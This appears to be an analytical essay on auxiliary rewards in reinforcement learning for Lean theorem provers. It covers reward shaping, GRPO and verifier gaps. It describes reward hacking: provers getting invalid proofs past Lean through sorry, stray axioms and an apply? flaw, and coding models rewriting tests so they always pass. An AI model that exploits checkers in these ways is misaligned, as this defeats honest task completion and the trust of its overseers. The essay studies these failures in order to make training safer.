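# Whether auxiliary rewards for theorem provers are safe only if the final kernel check cannot be fooled

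## How provers are rewarded and what the final check covers

An AI theorem prover is a program, now usually a large language model, that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language a computer can check. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step, as it does for proofs written by mathematicians. Developers train provers by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a theorem, the proof assistant accepts or rejects the attempt, and training makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely.

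A prover's final reward is usually 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for anything else. On hard theorems it is nearly always 0, so many developers also give auxiliary rewards for partial progress or style. The common defence is that these rewards can't do much harm, because a proof counts only if the proof assistant accepts it. The strength of this defence depends on how proofs are accepted, which involves more than logic.

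### From a statement to a 1 or a 0

Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the project's introductory textbook, has a theorem small enough to follow all the way through:

```
theorem test (p q : Prop)   -- any two propositions
    (hp : p) (hq : q)       -- a proof of each
    : p ∧ q ∧ p := by       -- the claim
  apply And.intro           -- leaves two goals: p, and q ∧ p
  exact hp                  -- leaves q ∧ p
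  apply And.intro           -- leaves two goals: q, and p
  exact hq                  -- leaves p
  exact hp                  -- leaves nothing
```

Lean ignores the comments after the dashes. The first three lines are the statement. It takes two propositions, p and q, assumes a proof of each (named hp and hq), and asserts "p and q and p". The other five lines are tactics, instructions for building a proof. `apply And.intro` splits the goal into two goals, p and q ∧ p. `exact hp` closes the goal p with the assumption hp. The next `apply And.intro` splits q ∧ p in the same way, and the last two lines close the two remaining goals.

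Strictly speaking, none of this is the proof yet. Lean runs the tactics during elaboration, the stage that translates what people write into a much simpler core language, and out of it comes a proof term:

```
fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, hq, hp⟩
```

In Lean's logic, a proof of "A and B" is a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B, so this term is a pair inside a pair. The kernel, the small core of Lean that makes the final check on proof terms, works out what the term proves. The inner pair holds hq and hp, so it proves q ∧ p. With hp in front, the whole term proves p ∧ q ∧ p, which matches the statement. If the term were ⟨hp, hq, hq⟩, the last slot would hold a proof of q where the statement requires a proof of p, and Lean would reject it. The same chapter gives a two-line script for this theorem that produces exactly the same term, so the kernel's result is the same either way.

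This division of labour makes proof assistants attractive for training AI. Tactics are programs, some of them large, and they can have bugs. But Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains that the elaborator fills in whatever the user left out, so the kernel only has to check a fully explicit term against a fixed set of rules. The kernel does not search or solve for unknowns. A buggy tactic can waste time or build a bad term, but the kernel should reject a bad term. A language model can therefore write a proof by any method, and the people training it need to trust only the kernel, which is a small program.

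Rewards are issued not by the kernel but by a harness, the software around it that submits the model's text to Lean, reads the output and turns it into a number. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) called Lean through a command interface and allowed 15 seconds per attempt. Under such a rule, a correct proof that needs 20 seconds gets no reward. They also tried limits of 5, 10 and 30 seconds. The 5-second limit worked worst because even fairly simple proofs ran out of time. Limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes worked better than 30, which they attributed to the model learning shorter proofs. The harness therefore had some influence on the kind of proof the model learned to write, apart from whether the proof was valid.

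### sorry and axioms

Suppose the prover gets four of the five tactics right and writes `sorry` for the last. `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and people often use it in unfinished proofs. Lean closes the goal using an axiom called sorryAx and prints a warning rather than an error. Lean's *Axioms* explains that finished proofs should never contain sorryAx because it can prove anything.

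An axiom in Lean is a constant that the user postulates without proof. The kernel checks that a term uses its axioms correctly, but not whether they are true. One line declaring an axiom of type False is enough to prove 2 = 5, and the kernel correctly accepts that proof because 2 = 5 follows from the axiom.

Three axioms are standard in Lean and harmless, though the little theorem above needs none of them. Propositional extensionality (`propext`) makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. Choice (`Classical.choice`) picks an element from any type that has one, and ordinary reasoning by "either P or not P" depends on it. `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal once a mathematician has grouped them into classes, as when the fractions 1/2 and 2/4 become the same number. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems,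 and a well-designed harness rejects any proof that uses an axiom other than these three.

### Why a 0 or a 1 teaches so little

Most current provers learn by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each theorem, the model writes a group of attempts. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Training makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) points out that if every attempt fails, the theorem contributes no learning signal, because every reward equals the average.

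If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a theorem that the model proves once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 32 attempts, the size that He and colleagues used, has about a 0.32% chance of containing a proof. Roughly 312 groups out of 313 would therefore give the model nothing to learn from. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used 256 theorems in each training round, with 32 attempts at each. If all 256 were this hard, all 8,192 attempts would fail in 44% of rounds.

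Developers mostly leave such theorems out. Ren and colleagues kept only problems that their model could already sometimes solve, and He and colleagues chose 10,000 statements that an earlier search had solved using a great deal of compute. This is sensible, but it removes the theorems for which a better prover would be most useful.

Another remedy is wider exploration, in which the prover makes more attempts, or more varied ones, to try to find a proof it would rarely write. *GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) resamples a theorem when every attempt in a group fails, up to a limit such as three rounds. On the theorem above, three rounds would raise the chance of a success from 0.3% to about 1%.

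### Two ways to add a reward

Auxiliary rewards address the same problem by distinguishing between failures. Kim and Yun score individual tactics. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05 and each one from the error onwards gets −0.1, so the model learns something about where it went wrong. With 64 attempts per problem, one of their models gained 2.5 percentage points on MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, compared with 1.2 points from the final reward alone. Ren and colleagues split hard theorems into subgoals and trained on each subgoal as a separate theorem. Early in training, they also penalised proofs that left out the planned lemmas. Other developers use a critic, a second model that estimates how promising a partial proof is.

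Write V for the final reward, A for the auxiliary score and w for the weight it gets. The total reward R then usually takes one of two forms:

- added: R = V + wA
- gated: R = V(1 + wA)

When a proof is accepted (V = 1), the added and gated forms both give a reward of 1 + wA. They differ only on rejected attempts, where the added form gives wA and the gated form gives 0.

He and colleagues use a gated reward. They multiply Lean's 0 or 1 by a factor that runs from about 0.75 for the most likely accepted proof in a group up to 1 for the least likely, which encourages variety without rewarding failed attempts. But when every attempt in a group fails, all 32 rewards are still 0, and people wanted auxiliary rewards because of these groups.

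The added form does help there, but keeping the auxiliary term small gives no protection on the hardest theorems, at least under standard GRPO. In a group of 32 failures the rewards are just wA, and w cancels when GRPO divides by their spread. A weight of 0.01 then pushes the model as hard as a weight of 1. Kim and Yun's version avoids this because it doesn't rescale the tactic scores, and because those scores are all negative in a failed proof, so a good failure is discouraged less than a bad one but never reinforced.

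### Four things the check must get right

He et al. call Lean "a perfect verifier", and many others in the field describe it similarly. Lean's developers are more guarded. In their manual, they distinguish honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. They put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. A model can produce such a proof without ill intent if it has come across an output that receives a reward of 1.

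The final check means everything that decides the final reward, and it has four separate jobs. The earlier small theorem shows how each could fail even if the other three are done correctly.

First, the kernel must accept only terms that follow its rules. A soundness bug might let it pass ⟨hp, hq, hq⟩ as a proof of p ∧ q ∧ p, and Lean's developers have issued a release to fix one that allowed a proof of False. A check that cannot be fooled is therefore an idealisation, though perhaps a useful one.

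A proof that ends in `sorry`, or that declares a convenient axiom of its own, can pass even a kernel that has no bugs.

The proved statement must also be the right one. If the submission includes its own definitions or notation, the prover could change what ∧ means, so that the line still reads p ∧ q ∧ p but asserts something weaker. The kernel would then correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem. The check must therefore compare the proved statement with the given one, including every definition it depends on. Tools such as Lean's comparator can do this, but they can't catch a mistake made in translating the original problem into Lean. According to the manual, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

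Last, the harness must report the kernel's verdict accurately. If it treats a crash as a success, or searches the output for a phrase that the model's own code can print, the model can receive a reward of 1 for a proof the kernel did not accept.

A false accept is a submission that passes without proving the intended theorem, whichever of the four let it through. A check's verifier gap is the set of false accepts it allows.

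### The two claims

People arguing over auxiliary rewards conflate two claims that can be true or false independently. One is that an incorruptible final check is *necessary* for auxiliary rewards to be safe, so any gap in the check makes them dangerous. The other is that such a check is *sufficient*, so developers who have one can reward partial progress however they like.

The natural baseline for judging safety is the same training with the final reward alone. Compared with that baseline, an auxiliary reward is safe if it does not raise the rate of false accepts and does not displace real proving, for instance by teaching the model to collect partial credit instead of finishing proofs.

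A single well-documented case in which a prover was trained with an auxiliary reward and a check that can be fooled, and no harm resulted, would count against the claim that safety requires a check that cannot be fooled. Whether such a check is enough for safety depends entirely on whether auxiliary rewards displace the goal of proving theorems, since the check accepts no invalid proofs with or without those rewards.

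There is already some evidence on displacement, and it does not favour the claim in its unrestricted form. Yan and colleagues trained a prover with an added reward that gave equal weight to correctness (+1 or −1), brevity (−1 to 1) and avoiding repetition (−1 to 1). A short, tidy failure can earn −1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 0.8, while a correct but long and repetitive proof earns 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. GRPO would then push the model towards the failure. Compared with training on correctness alone, the pass rate on MiniF2F fell from 84.8% to 83.2%, and the number of solved problems on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, fell from 27 to 24. These drops are small, and the proofs did become shorter, as intended, but the drops occurred without anything having to fool Lean. For hard theorems, Yan and colleagues' remedy is to make an attempt more or less likely based only on whether Lean accepts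 it, and to use the other scores only to adjust by how much.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) provides a clearer example from a related task, in which a model sees a conjecture and must either give a counterexample or abstain. Under a reward with partial credit, a well-formed but wrong answer to a false conjecture earned between 0.10 and 0.35, and abstaining carried a penalty of 0.20. The model learned to answer nearly always, abstaining on 2% of test problems, compared with 10% under a reward given only for real counterexamples. It also kept proposing counterexamples to true theorems.

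## The case that a final kernel check makes auxiliary rewards harmless

Yan and colleagues' prover got worse even though nothing fooled Lean, so a defence of auxiliary rewards needs to show more than that the kernel check determines which proofs count. The best version of the defence relies on a 1999 theorem about a kind of bonus that leaves the ranking of behaviours exactly as it would be under the final reward alone. If developers add only bonuses of that kind, and only real proofs earn the final reward, then proving theorems remains the prover's best strategy, and the bonuses can only affect how quickly it learns to prove them.

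### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential, written Φ, which attaches a number to every state the learner can be in. For a prover, a state is a partly written proof. A tactic that takes the proof from state s to state s′ earns the bonus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of any other reward. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. GRPO doesn't discount, so for most current provers γ is 1 and the bonus is simply the change in potential.

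Take the five-tactic proof of p ∧ q ∧ p from earlier, and let Φ be −0.1 for every goal still open:

| Tactic | Open goals afterwards | Φ afterwards | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | −0.1 | |
| `apply And.intro` | 2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| `exact hp` | 1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| `apply And.intro` | 2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| `exact hq` | 1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| `exact hp` | 0 | 0 | +0.1 |

The bonuses add up to 0.1. Opening an extra goal costs 0.1 and closing it pays 0.1 back, which leaves only the payment for the goal that the theorem started with. Much the same happens with any potential and any number of tactics N, because each intermediate state enters the sum twice, once with a plus and once with a minus:

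[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

With discounting, the sum is γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every attempt at a given theorem. The other term depends on where the attempt ends, and *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that it can change which policy is best. In one example, a learner chooses between two end states. One is worth nothing but has a potential of 1,000, and the other is worth 100 and has a potential of 10. Without discounting, the learner gets 1,000 for entering the worthless state and 110 for entering the good one. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends, whether or not it succeeded.

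Under that rule, a prover that gives up on the small theorem after two tactics gets −0.1 for the first and +0.2 for the second, because stopping resets the potential from −0.2 to 0. Its bonuses again total 0.1. The finished proof earns 1.1 and the abandoned one 0.1, the same difference as between the 1 and 0 they would have earned without bonuses. The average reward of every policy (a way of choosing what to write next) therefore shifts by the same constant, −Φ(s₀). As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, this preserves the ordering of all policies, not only which one is best, so a mediocre prover can't overtake a good one by collecting bonuses.

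Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a bonus must take this form if it is to be safe in every environment, whatever the rewards are and whatever the actions lead to. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a qualified claim. A bonus of another form may be harmless in a particular environment, but its formula alone is not enough to show that.

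Bonuses of other forms can encourage the wrong behaviour. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A prover could similarly alternate between `rw [h]`, which rewrites the goal using an equation h, and `rw [← h]`, which usually undoes the change. A positive reward for every error-free tactic would encourage this. If the potential depends only on the goals still open, the round trip gives no net reward.

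### Lean as a step-by-step source of reward

Kim and Yun use this theory to interpret their tactic scores, so their prover is a good test of how far the guarantee holds in practice. After each attempt, they split the proof into tactics and find the errors in Lean's output. If Lean accepts the whole proof, every tactic scores 1. Otherwise, tactics before the first error get a penalty of d₁ = −0.05, and those from the error onwards get d₂ = −0.1. They call this treatment of the later tactics first-error propagation. A tactic after the error builds on a state that the proof never properly reached, so it means little if Lean finds no error in it.

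Training then assigns each token (a word or fragment of a word) a value from GRPO's usual comparison of whole attempts, which is the same for every token in an attempt. For the first token of each tactic, it combines this value with the tactic's score minus the group's average final reward. That token is normally part of the tactic's name, such as `apply` or `have`, and the choice of tactic determines much of what follows.

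Kim and Yun sampled four attempts per theorem. If one of the four succeeds, the average final reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every token of the successful proof then gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43 ≈ 1.73, and the first token of each tactic gets another 0.75. Every token of the failed attempts gets −0.58, and the first token of each tactic gets another −0.30 before the error and −0.35 from the error onwards. Within a failed attempt, steps before the error and steps from the error onwards therefore differ by only 0.05, far less than successful and failed attempts differ. This small difference matters most when all four attempts fail, because comparing whole attempts then contributes nothing.

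They trained two existing 7-billion-parameter provers on 10,000 examples. They tested the provers on MiniF2F and on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, and counted a problem as solved if any of 32 or 64 attempts succeeded.

| Prover | Benchmark | Attempts | Before this training | Final reward only | With tactic scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean | MiniF2F | 32 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 57.1% |
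| STP-Lean | MiniF2F | 64 | 56.7% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| STP-Lean | ProofNet | 32 | 17.2% | 17.4% | 18.6% |
| STP-Lean | ProofNet | 64 | 19.1% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | MiniF2F | 32 | 54.9% | 55.3% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | MiniF2F | 64 | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | ProofNet | 32 | 16.8% | 16.8% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | ProofNet | 64 | 17.7% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

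Adding tactic scores beats using the final reward alone in seven of the eight rows and ties in the other. The margins are small, between 0.4 and 1.4 points, and some of these results have a standard deviation close to one point. MiniF2F's test set has 244 problems, so 1.3 points is about three of them. Still, these results show no sign that the model pursued the auxiliary reward at the expense of proving theorems.

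Kim and Yun also tried the tactic scores without comparing whole attempts. STP-Lean then solved 56.8% of MiniF2F with 64 attempts, hardly more than before training, and its ProofNet result fell from 19.1% to 17.9%. They conclude that the final reward provides the overall objective and the tactic scores help assign credit within it. This is close to what defenders of auxiliary rewards would predict.

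In another of their runs, both penalties were −0.1, so sound and broken steps in a failed proof scored the same. MiniF2F results barely changed (57.7% with 32 attempts and 58.7% with 64), but ProofNet results fell to 17.6% and 18.1%. Some of the gain on MiniF2F may therefore come from the extra weight on tactic names rather than from Lean's information about where a proof went wrong.

### Whether the tactic scores cancel

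In an appendix, Kim and Yun describe their ideal potential as the probability that the proof so far will end up valid. It would rise along a promising attempt and drop to zero at the first error. The theorem could cover bonuses built from such a potential, but nobody knows these probabilities, so they use the fixed scores instead. Kim and Yun then show that for any single attempt, they can work backwards from the end to construct a potential whose changes match the scores.

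That is true, but it works for any list of numbers. The theorem requires one potential that works for all attempts, and the tactic scores don't allow it. In the small theorem, the opening `apply And.intro` scores 1 if the attempt later succeeds and −0.05 if it later fails, although the states before and after it are the same in both cases. The theorem also requires both attempts to collect the same total, but the five-tactic proof collects 5 and an attempt that goes wrong at its fifth tactic collects −0.3. Kim and Yun present the potential as a way to think about their design and claim no formal guarantee.

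A simpler scheme that gives a fixed score for each error-free tactic, whatever the outcome, would fall outside the theorem. Each score can be written as the change in a potential that counts the error-free tactics so far. But Grześ's rule requires the last step to subtract everything the attempt has earned, and under this scheme the attempt would keep it.

The theorem is also about total rewards, while Kim and Yun credit each tactic only with its own score. They tried adding in the later rewards, which is closer to the theorem's setting, but that version solved 57.5% of MiniF2F with 64 attempts, compared with 59.2% for their main method.

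One of their failed proofs shows that the fixed scores don't measure whether a valid step brings the prover closer to a proof. The problem, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns functions on the integers that satisfy f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). The trained prover substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation and then tried `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic that can't handle an unknown function. Lean reported its first error at `omega`. The substitutions were valid but didn't help, so they would get the milder score given to any sound step in a failed proof. The true probability of success would probably have stayed flat or fallen as the prover made them.

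### What the guarantee leaves out

If a developer applies the shaping theorem exactly, the bonuses preserve the ranking set by the final reward, which goes to whatever the final check accepts. An invalid proof that passes the check earns 1, just as a valid proof of the same theorem does, and shaping shifts both totals by −Φ(s₀). If the invalid proof is easier to write, shaping leaves it exactly as attractive as before. Provers do find such proofs. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B exploited a flaw in Lean 4.9.0.

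Defenders can reply that the problem is with the check, not the auxiliary rewards, since the final reward alone would have created the same incentive. I think that reply is correct but incomplete.

 

Some evidence from programming supports this. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), coding models earned either all-or-nothing rewards or partial credit for each test passed. With partial credit, cheating took off slightly later, but the difference wasn't significant, and it ended at about the same level. Partial credit raised the average reward, so the first 50 cheats exceeded the average by less and training reinforced them less. This is only weak evidence about provers, because the task is different and the reward isn't potential-based. The theorem itself can't determine how bonuses change the hacked share during training.

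A final Lean check keeps false proofs out of the results, but Lean protects training only if it also decides the reward. To avoid waiting for slow checks, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, trained a prover using Lean's verdict for the roughly 43% of attempts where it arrived in time and a learned prediction of the verdict for the rest. When tested with Lean itself, the finished prover solved 62.2% of MiniF2F problems at the first attempt, against 62.4% for one trained on Lean's verdicts alone. During training, however, the share of invalid proofs that the predictor accepted rose from 17.8% to 28.9%, and in a run with a much weaker predictor it reached 99.6%.

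Another limit is that the theorem compares policies but doesn't describe how training gets from one to another. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, for several classical algorithms, potential-based bonuses have the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. A badly chosen potential can therefore start the learner with misleading estimates. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that the speed of learning depends on the potential. This matters because real training runs stop long before any guaranteed optimum. If the potential counts open goals, a buggy tactic that makes goals vanish is rewarded as progress, and a prover might settle on it earlier than it would have without the bonus.

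Standard GRPO compares whole attempts at the same theorem. A bonus that satisfies the shaping theorem adds the same constant to every attempt's reward, and that constant disappears when GRPO subtracts the average. With the goal-counting potential, 32 failed attempts would earn 0.1 each and teach the model as little as 32 zeros. The bonus is harmless here because it has no effect, though it can help a learner that credits individual tactics, such as one with a critic. Kim and Yun's scores don't cancel, which is why they provide a signal when every attempt fails.

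### How a bonus misleads under a perfect check

Even a perfect check does not make bonuses harmless if they don't cancel. Suppose a prover can prove a certain theorem 5% of the time with a serious attempt, and a proof earns 1. The developers also give 0.3 for a tidy unfinished attempt, with a clear plan and a few solved subgoals, which the prover can write every time. A serious attempt that fails is usually too messy to earn this bonus and gets 0. On average a serious attempt earns 0.05 and a tidy one 0.3, so the prover earns six times as much by never trying to finish. Serious attempts would earn more only if their success rate rose above 30%, which is unlikely once the prover has stopped practising them.

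GRPO would push the prover strongly toward tidy attempts. Suppose 16 of the 32 attempts in a group are serious and 16 are tidy. In 44% of such groups, no serious attempt succeeds, so training makes all the tidy attempts more likely and all the serious ones less likely. If one serious attempt does succeed, it gets an advantage of about +3.9, but the other 15 get −0.87 each, or −13 in total, while the tidy attempts get +0.57 each. Training then reinforces that particular proof but makes serious attempts less likely overall.

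Reducing the bonus is only a partial solution because harder theorems need smaller bonuses. On this theorem, any bonus below 0.05 would make serious attempts worthwhile on average, but on a theorem that the prover proves once in 10,000 attempts, the bonus would have to be below 0.0001. Potential-based shaping would solve the problem by taking back the 0.3 bonus when the attempt stopped.

Kim and Yun's design has a small flaw of this sort. An attempt that exceeds the 15-second limit gets tactic scores of zero, while one that fails with an error gets −0.05 or −0.1 for each tactic. When every attempt in a group fails, training therefore discourages timeouts least. The average length of their prover's proofs stayed stable, so the prover probably didn't learn to stall, but a perfect kernel would not have prevented it from doing so.

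### What gating gains and loses

A blunter remedy is gating, which gives the 0.3 only if the kernel accepts the proof. The tidy unfinished attempt then earns 0 and the serious one earns at least 0.05 on average, so the reward again favors trying to finish.

With a gate, the auxiliary reward can still change the ranking of policies, but the gate limits the resulting loss in success rate. Let the auxiliary score A run from 0 to 1, so that an accepted proof earns between 1 and 1 + w. A prover that succeeds with probability p then earns between p and p(1 + w) on average. The prover with the highest reward therefore has a success rate of at least the best possible rate divided by 1 + w. With w = 0.3, a prover that succeeds 80% of the time with elegant proofs (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04) would outrank one that always succeeds with ugly proofs (1.00), but a prover with a success rate below 77% could not.

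Developers in neighbouring fields have found gates useful. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent with bonuses for citing evidence and keeping costs down, where a gate withheld the bonuses if the answer was wrong. In *OpenReward* (2025), a model that judges long answers received a reward for using search tools, but only if its final judgment was correct. It searched too much without this gate, and too little when rewarded only for a correct judgment.

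*H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) compares gates directly on mathematics problems in ordinary language, with a language model judging both the answer and the reasoning. Accuracy was 45.65% with a full gate, 41.30% with a partial one and 39.13% with none. Without a gate, 34.2% of wrong answers got high marks for their reasoning. The direction of these results fits the argument, but training used 105 of the 151 problems, leaving 46 for testing, so the gap between a full gate and none is about three problems.

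For theorem provers the benefit is harder to see. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) added bonuses only to accepted proofs. The final reward alone brought their prover to 68.4% on MiniF2F with 32 attempts. A bonus based on the number of tactics gave 69.2%, one for using powerful automated tactics gave 68.0%, and one for reducing the number of open goals gave 67.2%. Each bonus changed the result by only one to three problems, and Ji and colleagues kept the final reward without a bonus. They also trained only on theorems that the model could already prove in one eighth to one half of its attempts, so successes were not very scarce.

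A gated bonus gives no signal when every attempt in a group fails, so how much signal is lost depends heavily on the difficulty of the theorem. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, only 19% of groups of 32 contain no proof, compared with nearly all groups on the earlier theorem, where the chance is one in 10,000.

*VeriGate* (2026) describes the opposite arrangement, in which a model's scores for individual reasoning steps count only when the final check gives no learning signal, so a failed attempt with high step scores never competes with a success in the same group. *VeriGate* reports much less reward hacking than when step scores replace the final reward. On the 5% theorem, the step scores would be used in about a fifth of groups. On the one-in-10,000 theorem, they would determine nearly everything the prover learned, and it could become very good at producing failed attempts that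 score well before it found a single proof to correct this.

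## The case that auxiliary rewards magnify any flaw in the check

Under the shaping theorem, auxiliary rewards leave the incentive to produce a false proof unchanged, but critics of current training think that incentive is already too strong. In May 2025, users of Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum, discussed how DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had got invalid proofs past Lean. The cause was `apply?`, a tactic that searches Lean's library for a lemma that fits the goal. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), in Lean versions before 4.20.0 this tactic could leave a gap in a proof without triggering the usual warning about `sorry`, and the theorem never went through the kernel's ordinary check.

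In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025) agreed with many others that developers needed better checkers, but doubted that this would be enough. GasStationManager is the pseudonym of the developer of SafeVerify, a tool that compares a submitted proof with the theorem it should prove and inspects its axioms. GasStationManager argued that a prover that explores enough will find any flaw in the checker, and will keep exploiting it if doing so earns reward. Current training methods therefore "incentivize the models to break the proof checker", and nobody gets a warning when a model succeeds.

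*A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) describes the same process, in which a model happens on a bug while trying millions of things and then learns to repeat what worked. Rute is more hopeful about checkers, since a small and heavily inspected one would have few flaws.

GasStationManager's argument concerns the final reward and would apply to a prover trained without auxiliary rewards. Auxiliary rewards could make the problem worse by widening the range of attempts, by preserving failed attempts that come close to an exploit, or by rewarding part of the exploit.

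### More variety reaches more flaws

Suppose that one attempt in a million is an invalid proof that the check would accept. A training round for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has 8,192 attempts. The chance of finding the flaw is then under 1% in one round and 56% over 100 rounds. If a reward for variety made such proofs ten times as common, the chance over 100 rounds would be above 99.9%.

How strongly GRPO reinforces a false accept depends on how many other attempts in the group succeed. If the false accept is the only success in a group of 32, it gets an advantage of about +5.6 and each failure gets −0.18. If half the group succeeds, the same false accept gets +1. Training therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on the hardest theorems, the ones wider exploration is meant to solve. The bonus for unlikely proofs proposed by He and colleagues would add to this at first. A newly discovered exploit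 is unlikely by definition, so it could receive up to a third more reward than the most likely accepted proof in its group. Once the exploit became common, the bonus would start to favour other proofs.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that models can come to rely on a flaw they rarely trigger at first. They trained models to add and subtract decimals with a check that also accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "python", the models learned to write Python-like code and make up its output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks, reports that accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct check. But the models did not learn to exploit a flaw that worked only half the time.

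That may help explain why DeepSeek's prover had not used the exploit everywhere, a question Chris Bailey raised in Rute's thread. The exploit may not have worked everywhere. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* reports that on one set of 200 physics problems, the prover tried something resembling the exploit on only one, and none of those attempts compiled.

Variety also leads to real proofs. If it makes both real and false proofs ten times as common, the share that are false stays the same, although the prover may discover the exploit earlier. The case against variety is strongest when the prover can't find a real proof, either because the theorem is too hard or because a mistake in translating it into Lean made the statement false.

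### Near misses that survive

Exploits often fail at first. If the model is rewarded only for passing the final check, failed exploits earn nothing, and training may eliminate them before one works. Auxiliary rewards could prevent this by giving failed exploits partial credit.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small coding models write access to the tests that scored their programs, and an exploit developed in stages. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models first rewrote the tests with checks that their own programs couldn't pass. They then went back to solving the problems honestly. After about 25 training steps they returned to rewriting the tests and replaced the checks with print statements that always passed. A failed rewrite still earned 0.5 if it compiled, which may have sustained the rewriting. But an honest failure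 that compiled earned the same, and Wu and Tang varied the supply of honest reward rather than this bonus.

There is a more general reason to care about failed exploits. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied how the hacked share q changes under a 0-or-1 reward, with training idealised as a smooth climb towards higher reward. They assumed that the check never rejects a correct answer, and proved that q grows exactly when

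(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions in the model's parameter space that make correct proofs, false accepts and rejected attempts more likely, respectively. The second term is never negative, and for given directions it grows with q, so hacking can reinforce itself. The first term depends on what the rejected attempts look like and can be positive or negative.

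Suppose, as a toy model, that training can change only how often the prover uses one tactic. All false accepts use it, and so do 20% of correct proofs. The condition for the hacked share q to grow is then that accepted attempts use the tactic more often than rejected ones do. With q at 1%, accepted attempts use it 20.8% of the time. If 30% of rejected attempts also use it, training discourages the tactic and q falls. If only 10% of them do, q rises, even though the accepted proofs are the same in both cases. Failed exploits thus offer some protection, because they raise the tactic's share of rejected attempts.

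Partial credit can remove that protection. Suppose the check accepts 5% of attempts, 30% of the rejected ones use the tactic, and those earn a bonus because the tactic makes goals disappear. A bonus of just over 0.02 is then enough to make training favour the tactic, so q rises. If the check accepts only 1% of attempts, a bonus of 0.005 is enough. A bonus that went mainly to rejected attempts without the tactic would instead push q down. The effect depends on which failures the auxiliary reward favours, and developers who don't know about a flaw can't check this in advance.

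### When the bonus pays for the gap

A more direct problem arises if the auxiliary scheme rewards part of an exploit as good work. The five-tactic proof of p ∧ q ∧ p, with Kim and Yun's tactic scores, is again an example. The fourth tactic should be `exact hq`, but the prover might instead write `exact hp`, which has the wrong type, or `sorry`, which closes the goal with only a warning. After `sorry`, the fifth tactic works normally.

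| Fourth tactic | Final check | Scores of the five tactics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `exact hp` (error) | rejects | −0.05, −0.05, −0.05, −0.1, −0.1 | −0.35 |
| `sorry`, and the harness notices | rejects | −0.05 each | −0.25 |
| `sorry`, and the harness doesn't notice | accepts | 1 each | 5 |
| `exact hq` (correct) | accepts | 1 each | 5 |

This example is hypothetical, and Kim and Yun report no such proofs. It applies their published rule literally, and that rule makes no exception for `sorry`. A harness can easily search for the word `sorry`, so a tactic that leaves the same gap silently, as `apply?` could, is more worrying. Kim and Yun trained with a release candidate of Lean 4.9.0, the version in which DeepSeek's prover exploited that flaw.

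When the harness detects the gap and every other attempt in the group also fails, the differences in how strongly training discourages each tactic are small. Training discourages `sorry` half as strongly as it does the honest mistake, and just as strongly as it would a correct `exact hq` in a proof that went wrong at the fifth tactic.

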